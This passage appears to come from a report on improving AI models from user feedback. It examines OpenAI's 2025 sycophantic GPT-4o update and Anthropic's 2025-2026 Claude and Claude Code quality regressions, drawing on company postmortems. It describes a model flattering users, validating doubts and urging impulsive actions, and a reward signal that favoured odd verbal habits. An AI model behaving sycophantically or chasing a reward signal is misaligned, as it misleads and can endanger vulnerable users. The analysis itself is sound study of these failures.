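These results are more encouraging than those of Liu, Zhang and Choi, whose use of feedback lowered scores on complex requests, possibly because they trained models to imitate a new answer written in response to the complaint, while this method adjusts the words of the old one. Detailed criticism may also be easier to learn from than a single score. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that step-by-step criticism improved a model's results by 16 points more than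 a right-or-wrong reward did. But another model wrote that criticism, and users rarely explain an error step by step.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make a model unsafe. It could also learn from a user who wrongly corrects a true answer.

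## Case reports: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Claude in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings, and began withdrawing it four days later because it was too sycophantic. In 2025 and 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse before Anthropic worked out why. Both companies later published postmortems explaining what went wrong.

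### How ChatGPT became sycophantic

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it more recent data.

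Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, take an invented example in which the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.74. Suppose two changes each raise the weight of ratings by 10 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.82 to 0.76, but with both, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76.

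The new version did more than flatter people. OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, had experienced staff try the model, and then ran a small A/B test. The evaluations of the April update generally looked good, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, which models were supposed to avoid under the Model Spec.

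The A/B test was favourable too. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to this subjective impression.

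The figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so it should have expected a good result.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions about sycophancy but writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific objection than its own account suggests.

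### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

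That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose the version's gains in science, mathematics and coding. An A/B test against the current version cannot show that the current version already flatters people too much.

There had been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. A count of complaints would have missed these emails because the senders were delighted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how much the chatbot's sycophancy contributed or how common the harm was. OpenAI's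 website warned that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but the warning was the same for every answer.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account three days later, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

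### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the systems that run the company's models made their answers worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, where the answers were worse. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how servers shared the work made the problem more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. After a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

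**Corrupted text.** On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers. Claude occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English prompt might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

**Lost tokens.** Claude generates text by choosing at random among the most probable next tokens. Some servers found these tokens with a fast, approximate method that occasionally gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. In late August, Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the most probable token was sometimes left out. If that token had a probability of 95%, Claude would have had to choose among the tokens that shared the remaining 5%. The fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated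 conditions, including whether engineers were running debugging tools.

### Why the early complaints looked like ordinary variation

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. An example with invented error rates shows why. If each answer had a 10% chance of being bad on the right server and a 30% chance on the wrong one, someone who sent 20 messages would get an average of two bad answers on the right server and six on the wrong one.

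With millions of users, however, many people will get six bad answers by chance. If 0.8% of these conversations take place on the wrong server, chance alone will explain about 70% of those with six or more bad answers. If the share rises to 16%, chance will explain only about 9%. So a developer would have had good reason to doubt an individual complaint in early August, but much less reason by the end of the month.

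Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when reports became more frequent and persistent. It did not at first link the surge in reports on 29 August to a seemingly routine change to its servers. Because the faults affected different models and services at different rates, some people saw serious problems while others saw none.

The company's tests did not reproduce what users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. A user's report can therefore register dissatisfaction and also give engineers an example to examine.

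Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but that this time Anthropic had confirmed a problem lasting 56.5 hours.

Anthropic disclosed the full extent gradually. On 9 September, its status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) said the problem had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem, published on 17 September, added that about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The figures are compatible because frequent users have many chances to be affected. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

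Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and reversed the changes that had caused the other faults. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters. To catch future problems, it developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and planned to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

### Three changes to Claude Code

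About six months later, Claude Code users complained of another decline. This time the underlying models were unchanged. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the problems to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made it slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

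On 26 March, Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made an edit. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of its reasons and became forgetful and repetitive. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

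On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was rather wordy, and the instruction was meant to shorten its output. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later because it made the agent worse at coding.

| Dates in 2026 | Known problems in effect |
|---|---|
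| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort, discarded reasoning |
| 7–9 April | Discarded reasoning |
| 10–15 April | None |
| 16–20 April | Brevity instruction |

A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A user who kept the default effort setting and often returned to old sessions would have had two problems in late March, then one, and then none. Anthropic saw all users' complaints together, and they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

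Complaints also continued after the first two problems had ended. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread dissatisfaction on 14 April, when none of the three problems was in effect. People may have been recalling earlier sessions or using an old version of the program, but there may also have been faults that the postmortem does not cover.

### Why Anthropic's own use and tests missed the problems

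Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, which was slightly different from the one customers had. An unrelated internal experiment made the discarded-reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

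Anthropic tested the brevity instruction internally for several weeks and found no drop in the scores it checked. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic's internal evaluations had measured a small loss from lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to conclude that the evaluations missed all three problems.

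Afterwards, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version and to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce intelligence, so that it has time to observe their effects. Anthropic then tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the bug that discarded reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

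### Users' criticism and Anthropic's reply

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that from late February into early March Claude began to read less before making changes, and concluded that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

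Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He pointed out that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so Laurenzo's files might not include all the reasoning that took place. He also defended medium effort as "a sweet spot" for most users. The hidden reasoning is a fair objection to her estimates of how much Claude was thinking, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files. The changes of 26 March and 16 April also can't explain a shift that she dated to several weeks earlier.

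Cherny said that a message in the program had announced the lower effort. One user replied that they had noticed the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Users may not connect an announced change with worse results later.

After the postmortem, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and others suspected Anthropic of saving scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full.

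Anthropic also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. Even if this is true, customers could still get a less capable product, because the company deliberately lowered the effort setting in the software around the models. The change reduced computation per task, but this does not show that saving computation was the main motive.

Some criticism was about issues the postmortem did not cover. According to InfoQ, one user reported that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the new one. The user argued that these instructions made Claude less likely to describe its checks, and that those descriptions would have exposed mistakes. Others objected that Claude Code passed work to a cheaper model without making this obvious. In an automated process, the resulting errors might not surface until several steps later.

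### Ratings, complaints and internal tests compared

| Problem | Result of tests before release | How it came to light | Days from release to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sycophancy | Good scores, favourable A/B test, uneasy testers | Complaints and monitoring of early use | 4 |
| Claude: misdirected requests | No warning | Increasing complaints | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted text | No warning | Investigation prompted by complaints | 8 |
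| Claude Code: lower effort | Small loss of capability | Complaints | 34 |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | No warning | Complaints | 15 |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | No warning | Broader evaluations prompted by complaints | 4 |

The table leaves out the lost-token fault, which Anthropic reversed on different dates for different models. For ChatGPT, the four days end at the start of the rollback.

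In the ChatGPT case, aggregate ratings were misleading, but people who described the model in words identified the problem, including OpenAI's own testers, who raised it before the release. The Claude cases are less informative about ratings because Anthropic published no thumbs-up or thumbs-down figures, but they show that written complaints can reveal faults that tests have missed.

Written complaints are useful because they can describe a symptom, which also suggests what to measure. A developer can't tell from a thumbs-down whether an answer contained a stray Thai word or was just dull. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led the company to count the model's verbal habits. It found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. A later analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses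 but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. Staff then discovered that a reward signal for this personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.

How long each fault lasted depended heavily on how visible it was. OpenAI released its sycophantic model to all users within two days, and a single absurd reply was enough to show the problem. Anthropic's routing error lasted more than seven times as long as OpenAI's fault, but for most of that time it affected fewer than one request in 100.

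However, complaints are a poor guide to causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into reports that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse. The team linked each new report to the hardware that had handled the conversation, and examined more than 100 issues a day. They found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the apparent decline came from changes in how people used Codex. They were having more conversations long enough for the system to summarise and restart, which reduced accuracy.

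### The limits of these accounts

Companies decide what to publish about their own failures, and have reason to present them as understood and fixed. OpenAI did not publish the weight of its new ratings-based reward signal or the size of its A/B test results, so outsiders cannot check whether that signal mattered more than the other changes. It called its explanation an "early assessment". Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more directly that training on users' preferences was to blame, but many spoke anonymously, and readers cannot see the data behind their view either.

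Outside measurements are hard to compare with the companies' figures. Nolan cites the head of a security firm whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% figure is the effect of one instruction on one evaluation, so both figures can be correct, but neither measures the total effect on ordinary users.

The choice of cases also makes complaints look more reliable than they are. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 surges of complaints, and three lead to postmortems that confirm a fault. Someone who read only the postmortems would find that users were right every time, although investigators confirmed a fault in just 15% of the surges. The choice of cases also makes tests look less effective than they are, because companies rarely publish postmortems about bad updates that their tests stopped.

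Faults that neither users nor tests detect are missing from these case reports. Flattery, foreign characters and broken code are fairly easy to notice, but a slight rise in wrong medical advice might never produce enough complaints to prompt an investigation.
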